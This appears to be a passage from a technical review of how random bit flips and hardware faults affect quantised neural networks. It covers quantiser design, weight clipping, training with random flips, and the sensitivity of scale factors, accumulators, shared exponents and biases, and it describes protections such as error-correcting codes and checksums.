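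With only the weights exposed, every INT8 run gave the expected result. Accuracy fell to 84%, 70% and 20% in three FP32 runs. In a fourth, all the network's outputs became NaN, and the program reported the digit 0 each time. The worst INT16 run still had an accuracy of 93.6%. One INT16 run improved from 99.3% to 99.5% because a fault corrected two images that the network normally gets wrong.

The INT8 network was less exposed to errors, however, because its weights took up 154 kB, compared with 505 kB for FP32, and it finished its runs sooner. The error rates that Matana Luza and colleagues measured imply more than 50 flipped or stuck bits in the FP32 weights over the whole experiment, and about six in the INT8 weights. Fewer than one of those six would have been a sign bit. The experiment confirms that weights stored in a smaller format collect fewer faults, but six faults are too few to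 show how much harm each one does.

The results reversed when almost all the data was exposed. The FP32 network lost no accuracy, while the INT8 and INT16 versions each lost more than 10 points in one of the two tests. All three versions filled more than half of the memory in this experiment, so the integer versions were no longer much smaller targets. Matana Luza and colleagues think the main cause was block errors, in which a fault in the memory's control circuits corrupts up to 2,048 addresses at once.

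The expected number of block errors was less than one in every two runs, so which version lost accuracy depended largely on chance. FP32 should have had the most errors of every kind, yet it was the only version that did not lose accuracy. A block error can also corrupt variables that the program needs to run, and storing the weights as integers does not protect those variables.

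## Quantisation choices and training that raise tolerance

Two 8-bit networks with the same fault-free accuracy can behave very differently once bits flip. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier, with 5.5 million weights, on CIFAR-10 several times. Each time they changed one detail of the quantiser, the rule that turns real-valued weights into stored integers. They then flipped random bits in the stored weights and averaged the test error over the same 50 flip patterns for every network. Guessing among the ten classes gives an error of 90%.

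### Five quantisers of equal accuracy

Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. The figures are test errors in percent, ± the standard deviation across the 50 flip patterns.

| Quantiser (8 bits) | No flips | p = 0.01% | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63 | 10.70 | 86.01 ± 3.65 | 90.71 ± 0.49 |
| One range per layer | 4.36 | 4.82 | 5.51 ± 0.19 | 24.76 ± 4.71 |
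| Asymmetric range | 4.36 | 5.76 | 6.47 ± 0.22 | 40.78 ± 7.56 |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42 | 6.58 | 6.97 ± 0.28 | 17.00 ± 2.77 |
| Proper rounding | 4.32 | 4.60 | 5.10 ± 0.13 | 11.28 ± 1.47 |

Without bit flips, the five networks differ in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. At p = 0.05%, one is at chance accuracy, while another has lost less than one percentage point.

The first quantiser sets a single range from the largest weight in the network, so a flipped sign bit moves a weight by that largest value even in a layer whose weights are all small. Giving each layer its own range fixes this. The per-layer network reaches an error of 87% only at a bit error rate of p = 1.5%, about thirty times the rate that ruined the first network. Error power grows as pR², where R is the range, so a 30-fold increase in p offsets a reduction in range of about 5.5-fold, a plausible difference between the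 widest layer and a typical one.

An asymmetric range runs from the smallest weight in a layer to the largest, while a symmetric range extends equally far on either side of zero. Switching from symmetric to asymmetric raised the network's error rate at p = 0.5% from 25% to 41%, even though a shorter range should reduce the error power. For weights between −0.2 and 0.3, the range shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5, which should cut the error power by about 30%.

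The next change adds 127 to each integer so that it can be stored as an unsigned number. The last change divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to the nearest integer. Previously, the quantiser dropped the fractional part, as programming languages do when they convert a floating-point number to an integer. Rounding reduces the average error from half a step to a quarter of a step.

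### Does the unsigned encoding really help?

Stutz and colleagues attribute the poor result with asymmetric ranges to the sign bit. In two's complement, flipping a bit from 0 to 1 increases the integer, unless the bit is the sign bit, in which case the integer decreases. They argue that this makes sense when the range is centred on zero, because the integer then has the same sign as the weight, but not when the range is asymmetric.

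This seems unlikely to matter in their simulation, because the two encodings have the same expected squared error when flips in both directions are equally likely. Adding 127 instead of 128 only mirrors the errors, so a tiny average shift goes up instead of down.

The ± in the table doesn't settle the question, because it covers only the flip patterns and not the differences between training runs. With 50 patterns, the average for the signed network is accurate to about one point, so the gap between 41% and 17% is real for these two networks. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because the error climbs steeply around these rates. By interpolation, the unsigned network reaches an error of 41% at about p = 0.8%, so it tolerates roughly 1.6 times the bit error rate of the signed one. That is well within the factor of up to four that Pyne and colleagues found between training runs.

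The order of the changes also matters. With symmetric per-layer ranges and proper rounding, the error at p = 0.5% was 17.11%. Switching to asymmetric ranges and unsigned integers lowered it to 11.28%, and a reduction is expected because the ranges are narrower. Asymmetric ranges did harm only when the quantiser truncated fractions instead of rounding them.

### Rounding in 4 bits

Rounding made an even larger difference at 4 bits. Both networks were trained with weights limited to ±0.1. The one that dropped fractions had an error of 5.81% without bit flips and 90.40% at p = 0.05%, while the one that rounded had errors of 5.29% and 5.75%.

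Stutz and colleagues explain that a network learns during training to compensate for dropped fractions, but that the extra error shows up once bits flip. They report that rounding instead of dropping the fractions reduces the average weight error by about 67% in 4 bits and by 2% in 8 bits, at a bit error rate of 2.5%.

This explanation does not fully account for the results. The network that dropped fractions was already at chance accuracy at p = 0.01%, the lowest rate tested, even though only about 0.04% of its weights contain a flip and the rest are the same as in training. The 67% is also too large, because rounding should reduce the average error by about 28% in 4 bits and 3% in 8 bits if flips are independent and the fractions are spread evenly.

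One possible cause is that the test converted the weights to integers twice. The published training algorithm returns weights that it has turned into integers and back into real numbers, so flipping their bits requires a second conversion. Rounding gives the same integers again, but dropping fractions may not, because a weight of exactly 3 steps can come out of floating-point arithmetic as 2.9999999 and become 2. In 4 bits, that step is a seventh of the largest weight. If every weight lost one extra step, the reduction from rounding would be about 66%.

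The 8-bit figures offer some support. The unsigned network that dropped fractions lost 2.2 points between no flips and p = 0.01%, but only 0.4 points more by p = 0.05%, which suggests that part of the loss did not depend on the flips. However, the 2% reduction reported for 8 bits is inconsistent with an extra step in every weight. Running the test with the conversion and p = 0 would settle the question. Rounding is the better choice either way because it adds almost no computation.

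Normalisation also affects tolerance. Batch normalisation rescales activations with averages recorded during training, while group normalisation computes new ones for each image. Without flips, the classifier had a lower error with batch normalisation (3.83%) than with group normalisation (4.32%). At p = 0.5%, its error was 52.52% with batch normalisation and 11.28% with group normalisation. Flips change the activations, so the recorded averages no longer match them. When Stutz and colleagues computed the batch normalisation averages from the test images instead, the error fell to 9.63%.

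### Limiting the weights during training

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −w_max and w_max during training by replacing any weight outside these limits with the nearest limit after each update. The quantiser then fits its range to the clipped weights as usual.

| Limit on weights | No flips | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32 | 5.54 | 32.05 |
| ±0.15 | 4.42 | 5.31 | 13.08 |
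| ±0.1 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 8.93 |
| ±0.05 | 5.44 | 5.90 | 7.18 |
| ±0.025 | 7.10 | 7.40 | 8.18 |

A mild limit improves tolerance with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of ±0.05 lowers accuracy by 1.1 points without bit flips, and this loss still outweighs the benefit at p = 0.1%, so it is worthwhile only for memory with higher error rates.

When the range adapts to the weights, shrinking every weight by the same factor shrinks the errors by that factor too, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Smaller weights alone therefore don't explain why training with a weight limit helps. Stutz and colleagues tested this on a version of the classifier whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, by shrinking the weights of an ordinary network to the range of one trained with a limit of ±0.25. The error at p = 1% was 35.25% before shrinking and 35.28% after, while the network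 trained with the limit had 16.09%. The scaling constants of Fuengfusin and Tamukoh helped only because their format had a fixed range that the weights had not filled.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, favours high confidence in the right class, which requires large differences between the network's final scores. When the limit keeps every weight small during training, the network has to produce those differences from many weights. More of the weights then lie near the ends of the range, which lowers the crest factor, and each flipped weight contributes a smaller share of the result.

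To test this account, Stutz and colleagues weakened the reward for confidence by training the network towards a probability of 0.9 for the right class instead of 1. With the limit at ±0.15, the error at p = 1% rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, as expected. With ±0.05, it rose only from 7.18% to 7.30%, within the spread. Under this tight limit, the network probably needs most of its weights even to reach 0.9.

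Weights differ in size between layers, so a single limit may restrict only a few layers. Stutz and colleagues later gave each layer its own limit, proportional to the layer's weight range in an unrestricted network but never below a fifth of the largest limit. With the largest limit at 0.2, the error was 4.71% without flips and 6.53% at p = 1%, both lower than with a uniform limit of ±0.05.

### Training with random flips

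A network can also practise on corrupted weights. Each training step in the method of Stutz and colleagues works as follows:

1. Clip the weights and quantise them to integers.
2. Run a batch of images through the network with these weights and compute the gradient, the direction in which to change each weight.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, convert the integers back to real numbers, and compute a second gradient on the same images.
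4. Add the two gradients and use them to update the clean floating-point weights.

Training with random bit errors flips a new set of bits in the weights at every step. The errors don't accumulate because each update applies to the clean copy of the weights. Flipping bits from the start can prevent the network from learning anything, so training adds the flips only after the loss has fallen below a threshold. Computing a second gradient with the flipped weights doubles the computation, and in practice training took about three times as long. The trained network needs no extra computation when it runs.

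| Training (8 bits) | No flips | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quantiser only | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Flips at 1%, weights within ±1 | 7.38 | 11.10 | 14.90 | 21.08 |
| Weights within ±0.1 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Weights within ±0.1, flips at 1% | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| Per-layer limits | 4.96 | 6.21 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| Per-layer limits, flips at 1% | 4.62 | 5.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |

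Weight clipping provides most of the gain in tolerance. A network trained with bit flips and only a loose limit on its weights performs worse than one trained with clipping and no flips, both with and without faults. One reason is that flip training alone makes the largest weights larger, which widens the quantisation range and so enlarges every flip error.

Training with random bit flips matters more as the bit error rate rises, but the flip rate used in training must be high enough. At a bit error rate of p = 2.5%, the network with weights within ±0.1 had an error of 27.02% without flip training, 27.21% after training at a flip rate of 1%, and 10.91% after training at 2%.

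The results also hold for a 4-bit version, which had an error of 6.65% at p = 1% with per-layer limits and flip training, and for a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million weights. Tolerance is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, p = 0.1% added more than 3 points of error even with flip training. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, error rose by more than 7 points at p = 0.001% with the ordinary per-layer quantiser, and flip training had less of an advantage over clipping. Tolerances measured on CIFAR-10 therefore likely overstate those on larger problems.

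### Error patterns from real chips

Training on simulated random flips would be of little use if it failed on the errors of an actual chip. Stutz and colleagues used error maps from three SRAM chips at low voltage, placed the weights at various positions in the maps, and measured the average test error:

| Chip | Bit error rate | Best quantiser only | Weights within ±0.05 | Weights within ±0.05, flips at 1.5% |
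|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.86% | 23.57 | 7.17 | 7.04 |
| 1 | about 2.7% | 89.84 | 10.50 | 9.37 |
| 2 | about 1% | 74.00 | 10.02 | 9.00 |
| 3 | about 0.5% | 80.49 | 11.88 | 12.44 |

Errors on chip 1 are scattered much like independent flips. On chips 2 and 3 they line up along columns, so a single bad column can corrupt the top bit of many weights. The network with no special training had 80% error on chip 3, compared with 11% under independent flips at about the same rate. The independent-flip model can therefore greatly underestimate the error of such a network. The specially trained networks lost much less accuracy, although clipping alone did slightly better than flip training on chip 3.

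Some earlier methods measured the faults of one chip and trained the network on exactly that pattern. The resulting network almost never works on other chips or at other voltages. One network trained on a fixed pattern of faults in 2.5% of bits had an error of 7.87% with that pattern, but 14.14% with a subset of those faults covering 1% of bits, as would occur at a higher voltage. On chip 2, the same kind of mismatch raised the error from 10.76% to 85.84%. The network had apparently come to depend on the faults, so removing some of them increased its error. With random flips, the error always rose with the bit error rate p.

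### Flips in inputs and activations

The experiments so far flipped bits only in the stored weights. On a chip with low-voltage on-chip memory, images and activations pass through that memory too. Stutz and colleagues quantised both to 8 bits, then flipped bits once in each image and in the activations after every block of layers.

| Flips during training (per-layer weight limits) | No flips | Inputs, p = 0.5% | Activations, p = 0.5% |
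|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96 | 22.80 | 21.58 |
| Weights (1%) | 4.62 | 22.40 | 19.83 |
| Weights (1%), inputs (0.1%) | 5.50 | 9.10 | 25.83 |
| Activations (0.5%) | 5.43 | 21.90 | 10.16 |
| Weights (1%), inputs (0.1%), activations (0.1%) | 9.16 | 13.80 | 13.51 |

Tolerance to bit flips in the weights hardly transfers to flips in the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 8-bit numbers, so at p = 0.5% about 120 bits flip. Around 15 of these are top bits, each of which changes a colour value by half the full scale. Limiting the weights cannot make those errors smaller. Training on input flips does help, probably because the network learns to ignore isolated bad pixels.

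Training on all three kinds of flip raised the fault-free error from 4.96% to 9.16%. Most of the difficulty came from combining weight and activation flips. A designer could avoid this by storing activations at a safer voltage, but that requires separate memories.

### Learning the range

Clipping requires choosing limits, and limits that suit one network may not suit another. Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges*, learn a limit for each layer during training. Chitsaz Zade Allaf's master's thesis, *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs* (2023), describes the method in detail.

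Each layer's weights are quantised between −α and α, where α is a limit learned along with the weights. The loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)α² that pushes α down, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for tolerance of bit errors. Weights outside the range from −α to α are still updated as if there were no limit, so training can bring them back inside instead of widening the range. The gradient of α sums contributions from every weight outside the range, so the method divides it by the square root of the number of weights in the layer, which made training more stable.

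The penalty makes sense because the best range depends on the error rate. A narrow range cuts off large weights, while a wide one makes both the rounding and the flip errors larger. Adding up the three squared errors, with pR²/3 for the flips, gives the best limit for bell-shaped weights:

| Format | Best limit, no flips | Best limit, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 3.9 standard deviations | 1.9 |
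| 4 bits | 2.5 standard deviations | 1.8 |

At a bit-flip probability of p = 1%, flips cause so much more error than rounding that the number of bits hardly matters. Chitsaz Zade Allaf found the same trend numerically for several weight distributions and in a small network for handwritten digits.

The results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the trade-off. These are accuracies, not errors, for a 4-bit ResNet-18:

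| Penalty λ | No flips | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.07% | 63.26% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 69.28% | 66.96% | 36.83% |
| 0.5 | 66.56% | 65.11% | 47.26% |

At p = 0.2%, the learned ranges kept accuracy above 65%, compared with 53% for a standard method that learns its step size for accuracy alone and 41% for the per-layer clipping of Stutz and colleagues. Even the network trained with the strongest penalty lost about 19 points at p = 1%, so ImageNet networks remain much more fragile than the CIFAR-10 ones.

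The 8-bit ResNet-18 was less tolerant than the 4-bit one, scoring 52.49% against 68.33% at p = 0.05%. This does not mean that extra bits do harm. The method starts each layer near the range with the least rounding and clipping error. By the estimate above, that range is about 1.5 times as wide in 8 bits, which gives 2.4 times the flip error power. The 8-bit network also trained for only one pass through the data, against the 4-bit network's 110, which left little time for the range to shrink.

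In one thesis, training a 4-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with bit flips helped a little at p = 0.5%, but training failed to converge at 1%. Stutz and colleagues trained successfully at 2% and above. A likely reason is that they combine the gradients from clean and corrupted weights, whereas the thesis uses only the gradients from corrupted weights.

The gradient is also approximate, because a bit flip is not a smooth operation. Both methods pass the gradient through the flip as if it had no effect. Chitsaz Zade Allaf proposes a finer estimate that treats every stored bit as a random variable with its own probability of being 1. Training accounts for the flips, then adjusts these probabilities. The tests covered small networks with 2-bit weights.

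### Recent methods

Newer work tries to raise tolerance without the drop in accuracy that flip training causes. *MCEL* notes that this drop grows with the error rate used in training, and grows further when flip training is combined with other techniques for small devices, such as training a small network to imitate a larger one. It instead uses a loss function that enforces a margin between the right class and the others. As with weight clipping, the idea is that a larger lead for the right class leaves more room for errors. *LEAN* (2026) also uses the loss function, and aims to change how sensitivity is distributed among the weights.

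Some papers report high tolerance to stuck bits rather than random flips. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) reports that a 4-bit VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 tolerates faults in 20% of its bits, and a 3-bit version 30%. Each faulty bit is stuck at one value, and the method stores each weight as the nearest value that its faulty cells can still represent. Random flips can't be known in advance, so these rates are weak evidence of tolerance to them.

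Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small input changes designed to mislead it, can make the network less tolerant of hardware faults. *Mind the Scaling Factors* found that convolutional networks trained this way failed more often under such faults than ordinary ones, and that the scale factors of resilient and fragile networks differed greatly. Larger scale factors mean wider ranges, so the finding fits the error formula.

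### Would this work for floating-point weights?

Clipping weights would not help much in floating point. Halving a weight also halves its value after a top-exponent flip, but in FP32 that only reduces it from, for example, 3.4 × 10³⁷ to 1.7 × 10³⁷. Spreading the decision over more weights doesn't help either, because one such value is larger than millions of normal weights combined.

Flip training in FP32 or BF16 would have the same problem. At p = 1%, the CIFAR-10 classifier would have about 55,000 flipped top exponent bits in every training step, and the corrupted pass would produce only NaNs or meaningless gradients. For half of the steps to avoid such a flip, p would have to be about 10⁻⁷. In FP32, the corrupted weights in those steps would contain about 20 flips, nearly all of them harmless, so the network would learn almost nothing from them.

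Training with random bit errors might work in a format that limits the damage from each flip. In FP8 E4M3, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.1 into only 26, so a network with normalisation could perhaps learn to absorb a few such errors. Another option is to protect the top exponent bit and train with flips in the other bits. With that bit protected, floating-point networks already did better than fixed-point ones in Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's tests.

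## Where quantised networks can still fail badly: scales, accumulators and shared exponents

A bit flip in a stored INT8 weight cannot move it outside the INT8 range, but an INT8 network also contains numbers with a much wider range. Scale factors are usually floating point, the accumulators that hold sums of products are 32 bits wide, and biases and normalisation weights often stay in a high-precision format. Some newer formats also give each block of weights a shared exponent. These values usually make up a small part of the stored bits, so random flips rarely hit them, but one hit can corrupt a whole block, channel or layer.

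### Scale factors and zero points

Bacellar and colleagues analyse a layer that stores one scale factor S and one zero point Z, the integer that stands for the real value zero. Each weight is S × (w − Z), where w is the stored integer, so a neuron computes

    y  =  S × Σ xᵢ (wᵢ − Z)

If the bits of the scale S and zero point Z cannot flip, the expected squared error is S² times the expected squared error of plain integer weights. S is the format's step size, so this is the same as the fixed-point result, and the error stays bounded.

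If flips can also reach Z, the variance of the sum before scaling is

    Σ xᵢ² Var(wᵢ′)  +  (Σ xᵢ)² Var(Z′)

Random bit flips cause the same error variance in an 8-bit zero point as in an 8-bit weight. But every weight in the layer shares the zero point's error, so it adds up across a neuron's inputs, while the weights' own errors partly cancel. In a neuron with 1,000 equal inputs, the zero point therefore contributes 1,000 times as much variance to the output error as the weights do. That variance comes from a rare event, though, because the zero point has only 8 bits that can flip and the neuron's weights have 8,000.

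A bit flip in the scale factor S multiplies the whole layer's output by a constant. For weights between −0.3 and 0.3, S is 0.00234, and its FP32 exponent bits are 01110110. Flipping the top bit multiplies every weight by 2¹²⁸. Flipping the next 0 multiplies every weight by 256, so the largest becomes 77. Flips from 1 to 0, which do little harm to a single weight, shrink the entire layer by a factor of between 4 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Every exponent bit of a layer-wide scale therefore matters, not only the top one.

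Networks with scaled integer weights fail badly far less often than networks with FP32 weights, but their expected squared error can be about the same. A layer with a million weights has about a million dangerous bits in FP32 and only a handful in INT8. Bacellar and colleagues rank scaled integers between plain integers and floating point, arguing that they are more resilient than floating-point weights in expectation because most flips hit the integers. However, a top-exponent flip in an FP32 scale contributes about p × 2²⁵⁶ × y² to the expected squared error. With FP32 weights, the contribution is about p × 2²⁵⁶ × Σaᵢ², where the aᵢ are the products that add up to y. When the products have random signs, y² is typically about as large as Σaᵢ², so the two networks have roughly the same expected squared error.

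Bacellar and colleagues also give the share of a layer's bits that belong to the shared parameters. For n weights of B_w bits, a zero point of B_Z bits and a scale of B_S bits, it is

    (B_Z + B_S) / (n × B_w + B_Z + B_S)

One million INT8 weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point give 40/8,000,040, or 5 bits in a million.

The chance that at least one of those 40 bits flips doesn't depend on the size of the layer, so their small share doesn't make the layer safe at high error rates. At p = 1%, the chance is 33% per layer, and a network with 50 layers would almost certainly have several corrupted scales or zero points. A chip that runs at a voltage low enough to cause this error rate has to keep these parameters in safer memory. At p = 10⁻⁹, the chance across all 50 layers is 2 in a million.

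Bacellar and colleagues could hardly have detected this problem in their experiments. Their integer networks had two layers of weights and one scale per layer, which gave about 80 shared bits. Even at p = 10⁻³, flips would hit at least one of these bits in only 8% of trials.

Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, tested the shared parameters directly. They compiled a small 8-bit classifier of handwritten digits for a commercial accelerator, flipped the bits of the compiled file one at a time, and ran each damaged version on the real hardware. A single flip in a scale factor could reduce the network to random guessing. Between a fifth and a quarter of the bits in the file caused a crash, a system lock-up or a large loss of accuracy when flipped. That fraction would be much lower for a normal network, because this one took up only 5.8 kilobytes, and instructions and settings probably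 filled much of the file.

### One scale for every few weights

Many quantised networks have far more than one scale per layer. A single scale may cover a whole tensor, a channel or, in weight formats for language models, a short block of integers (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*). Smaller groups fit the weights more closely but store more shared bits. The table uses a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point for each group. Its last two columns apply the earlier 1 − e^(−Np) estimate to a model with 8 billion weights, where N is the number of scales.

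| Weights per scale | Shared bits, INT8 | Shared bits, INT4 | Top exponent bits in scales | p for an even chance of a flip in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 8,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 128 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 62.5 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32 | 13.5% | 23.8% | 250 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The same model in BF16 has 8 billion top exponent bits, and the chance that at least one of them flips reaches 50% at a bit error rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. Groups of 32 weights therefore improve the tolerable error rate by a factor of 32, far less than the factor of thousands or millions one might expect from the bounded errors of INT8 weights.

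A flipped scale in a small group also corrupts fewer weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single selected bit flip in one matrix of Llama-3-8B changed 1 weight in the unquantised version and 70 in a version quantised with AWQ, a common method for language models. A flip in a stored integer changes only that integer, so the AWQ fault must have hit a shared parameter. Seventy wrong weights out of billions would do no harm if each error were bounded. They are dangerous only when the scale becomes enormous, so the top exponent bit is again the main concern in small groups.

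Protecting the shared parameters takes little extra storage if the groups are large. An error-correcting code that repairs one flipped bit needs 6 check bits for the 40 bits of a scale and zero point. This adds almost nothing to the size of a layer with a single scale, 0.6% to INT8 groups of 128 values, and 2% to INT8 groups of 32. Storing three copies and taking a majority vote is simpler, but it adds 7.5% for groups of 128 and 27% for groups of 32.

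### Accumulators

The largest possible product of two INT8 numbers is 128 × 128 = 16,384. Flipping bit 30 of the 32-bit accumulator changes the sum by about 1.07 billion, which is 65,536 times as much. The effect on the network depends on what the hardware does with the sum next.

In a fully integer layer, the hardware multiplies the sum by a combined scale factor, rounds it and clamps it to the INT8 range of −128 to 127. If the factor is 1/512, a flip in one of the sum's lowest nine bits changes the output by at most one step, and a flip in bits 9 to 16 changes it by 1 to 128 steps. A flip in any higher bit pushes the output to one end of the range. Clamping limits the error to 255 steps, so flipping bit 30 is no worse than flipping bit 17.

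Other layers convert the sum to floating point without clamping it. If the normal sums in the example reach about 65,000, a flip in bit 30 produces an output about 16,000 times larger than any normal one. This increase is within a factor of four of the one caused by flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 number.

As *CREATE* also found, low voltage makes these high bits the most likely to fail. In gate-level simulations for *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026), timing errors occurred almost exclusively in the top seven bits of a 24-bit accumulator. Even the lowest of those bits is worth eight of the largest INT8 products. With more transistor variation, errors began around the 12th bit. Narrow weights don't protect a network against these arithmetic faults. Switching to INT4 inputs gave no safety margin, because the accumulator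 kept its width and its upper bits still switched in the same unstable way. Errors sampled from these simulations caused ResNet-50 to fail catastrophically.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in the INT32 results of matrix multiplications in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They quantised the inputs to INT8 and assumed that error correction protected the memory. Flips in low bits had negligible effects. They compared high-bit flips in two layers of the attention mechanism, K and O. Results from K return to INT8, while those from O, the final layer, stay in floating point. As the flipped bit's position rose, the damage levelled off in K but not in O.

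The most sensitive layers were O in both models and the compressing layer of each block. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation after these layers, which lets one huge error change every other value in the vector. Normalisation limited the damage from large errors in AlexNet, where each normalised value depended only on nearby ones.

Huang and colleagues found that the same compressing layers were sensitive and suggested that compression concentrates errors. But the O layer is also sensitive, even though it doesn't shrink its vectors, which favours the normalisation account. Clamping probably also explains part of the difference between O and K, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

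Xie and colleagues then varied the number of errors while keeping their sum constant. Layers like K tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious harm. Clamping should produce this pattern, because it shrinks huge errors but leaves medium ones unchanged. Sensitive layers coped only when the errors were many and small. Faults did more harm while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating the answer, because the model stores its results from the prompt and reuses them for every later word.

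Xie and colleagues protect the accumulators with a checksum. When the hardware multiplies two matrices, it can calculate from the inputs what each column of the result should sum to and compare that with the actual sum. Their circuit ignores small discrepancies, counts the larger ones and repeats the multiplication only if there are too many. It adds 1.42% to the area of a 256 × 256 array of arithmetic units and 1.79% to its power. For the K layers of OPT-1.3B at 0.72 volts, it reduced the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 18.54 to 0.29.

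Recomputation also uses energy, so the best voltage depends on the layer. On a chip that normally runs at 0.9 volts, total energy was lowest at 0.65 to 0.75 volts for most parts of OPT-1.3B, but at 0.82 to 0.83 volts for O and the compressing layer. The method used only about 3% less energy than earlier methods in those two layers, compared with 15% to 36% less elsewhere.

### Shared exponents

Block floating point stores one exponent for a group of values and a short mantissa for each value. The hardware can then multiply and add the mantissas as integers and handle the exponent once per block.

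The microscaling formats, an Open Compute Project standard, are a widely used form of shared exponent. *MFSA* (Wang, Bishop and Li, 2026) describes a layout in which 32 elements share an 8-bit scale. The scale has no sign or mantissa, only an exponent e that represents 2^(e − 127), and the code 255 means NaN. With INT8 elements, a block takes 264 bits.

Weights are usually small, so the top bit of the shared exponent is usually 0. Flipping it multiplies all 32 weights by 2¹²⁸, or turns them all into NaN if the scale was exactly 1. Each 264-bit block therefore has one dangerous bit, while BF16 has one in every 16-bit weight. At the same number of weights and the same bit error rate, the expected number of dangerous flips is 32 times lower than for BF16. As with groups of 32 weights that have floating-point scales, an 8-billion-weight model should have a 50% chance of at least one dangerous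 flip at p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a 1-billion-weight model at about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

This calculation assumes integer elements. FP8 elements have their own exponents, and flipping the top exponent bit of an E4M3 element can multiply it by 256. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit block format, stores the block scale as an E4M3 number. Flipping one exponent bit of the scale can therefore multiply the block by at most 256, which a network is much more likely to tolerate than a factor of 2¹²⁸.

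The accumulator design can also change the effect of a corrupted exponent. Wang and colleagues add blocks together by rescaling the running total to the scale of each new block. If a bit flip makes one block's scale 2¹²⁸ times too large, the rescaling wipes out the total so far, and rescaling back to normal for the next block usually overflows to infinity. They saw no such overflow in fault-free data from real language models.

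Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, tested a block floating-point accelerator at the circuit level. They flipped bits or held them at a fixed value in the memory latches and pipeline registers. For language models, they used a software simulator with the same fault behaviour. They defined the fault rate as faults per inference divided by the number of bits in the system. The models kept normal performance at fault rates below about 10⁻⁹, and every language model failed completely above 10⁻⁸.

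These limits are close to the estimate for blocks of 32, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The accelerator's blocks are whole rows or columns of a matrix, so they are usually longer and there are fewer exponents that errors can hit. With 128 weights per block, the estimate for a 1-billion-weight model rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁸, well above the observed limit. Zhang and colleagues also injected faults into the arithmetic, which the estimate leaves out.

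One study concluded that block floating point has no inherent resilience. It still fails suddenly, but probably at a higher error rate than BF16. Ko and colleagues found that the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B already lost accuracy at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and fell to chance at 10⁻⁹. Comparing the two studies suggests that block floating point tolerates roughly ten times the error rate, although they used different faults and tests.

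The location of a fault determined which bits were dangerous. In memories and buffers, at a fault rate of 10⁻⁷, exponent flips caused most failures and mantissa flips rarely caused any. In the arithmetic units, mantissa flips also did serious harm, and more than in ordinary floating point. Before the multiplication, the hardware shifts small mantissas right to match the shared exponent, so the intermediate results begin with a run of zeros. The final conversion to floating point uses the position of the first 1 to set the exponent. If a result begins with ten zeros and a flip turns the first zero into a 1, the exponent rises by 10 and the value becomes about 1,000 times too large. As in the accumulator problem, a wide integer sum passes into floating point without a clamp.

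In stored weights, a single-error-correcting code for the eight exponent bits needs 4 check bits per block, which is 1.5% of an INT8 block. Two extra copies of the top bit would take up 0.8%. The arithmetic needs separate protection. Zhang and colleagues use a checksum for the mantissas, compute each exponent sum twice during idle cycles, and duplicate the small circuits that convert between formats. They check the mantissas while they are still integers, because rounding in the floating-point results triggers false alarms. Their design detected at least 98% of errors and slowed the accelerator by 3.55% on average. It added 1.3% to 1.8% to the area and about 3% to the power of a 128 × 128 array, but 9% to 17% to the area and over 22% to the power of a 16 × 16 array. The design detects errors but doesn't correct them, so the system must still repeat the work.

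### Biases, normalisation weights and layers left in BF16

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each sum of products. Integer networks usually store it in INT32, at the same scale as the accumulator, so that the hardware can add it directly. Rounding a bias to 8 bits would shift every output it contributes to by the same amount. PyTorch keeps the biases of quantised layers in INT32 or FP32. Language models often leave normalisation weights in floating point too, as in the official files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

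Abumandour and colleagues studied deliberate attacks on these tensors but also measured random flips. In ResNet18, one random flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in an INT8 tensor. Across six image and speech networks, a flip in a typical bias tensor caused 65 to 12,000 times as much expected squared error in the network's final scores as a flip in a typical weight tensor. In four language models, flips in the high-precision tensors did substantially more damage than flips in the quantised weights.

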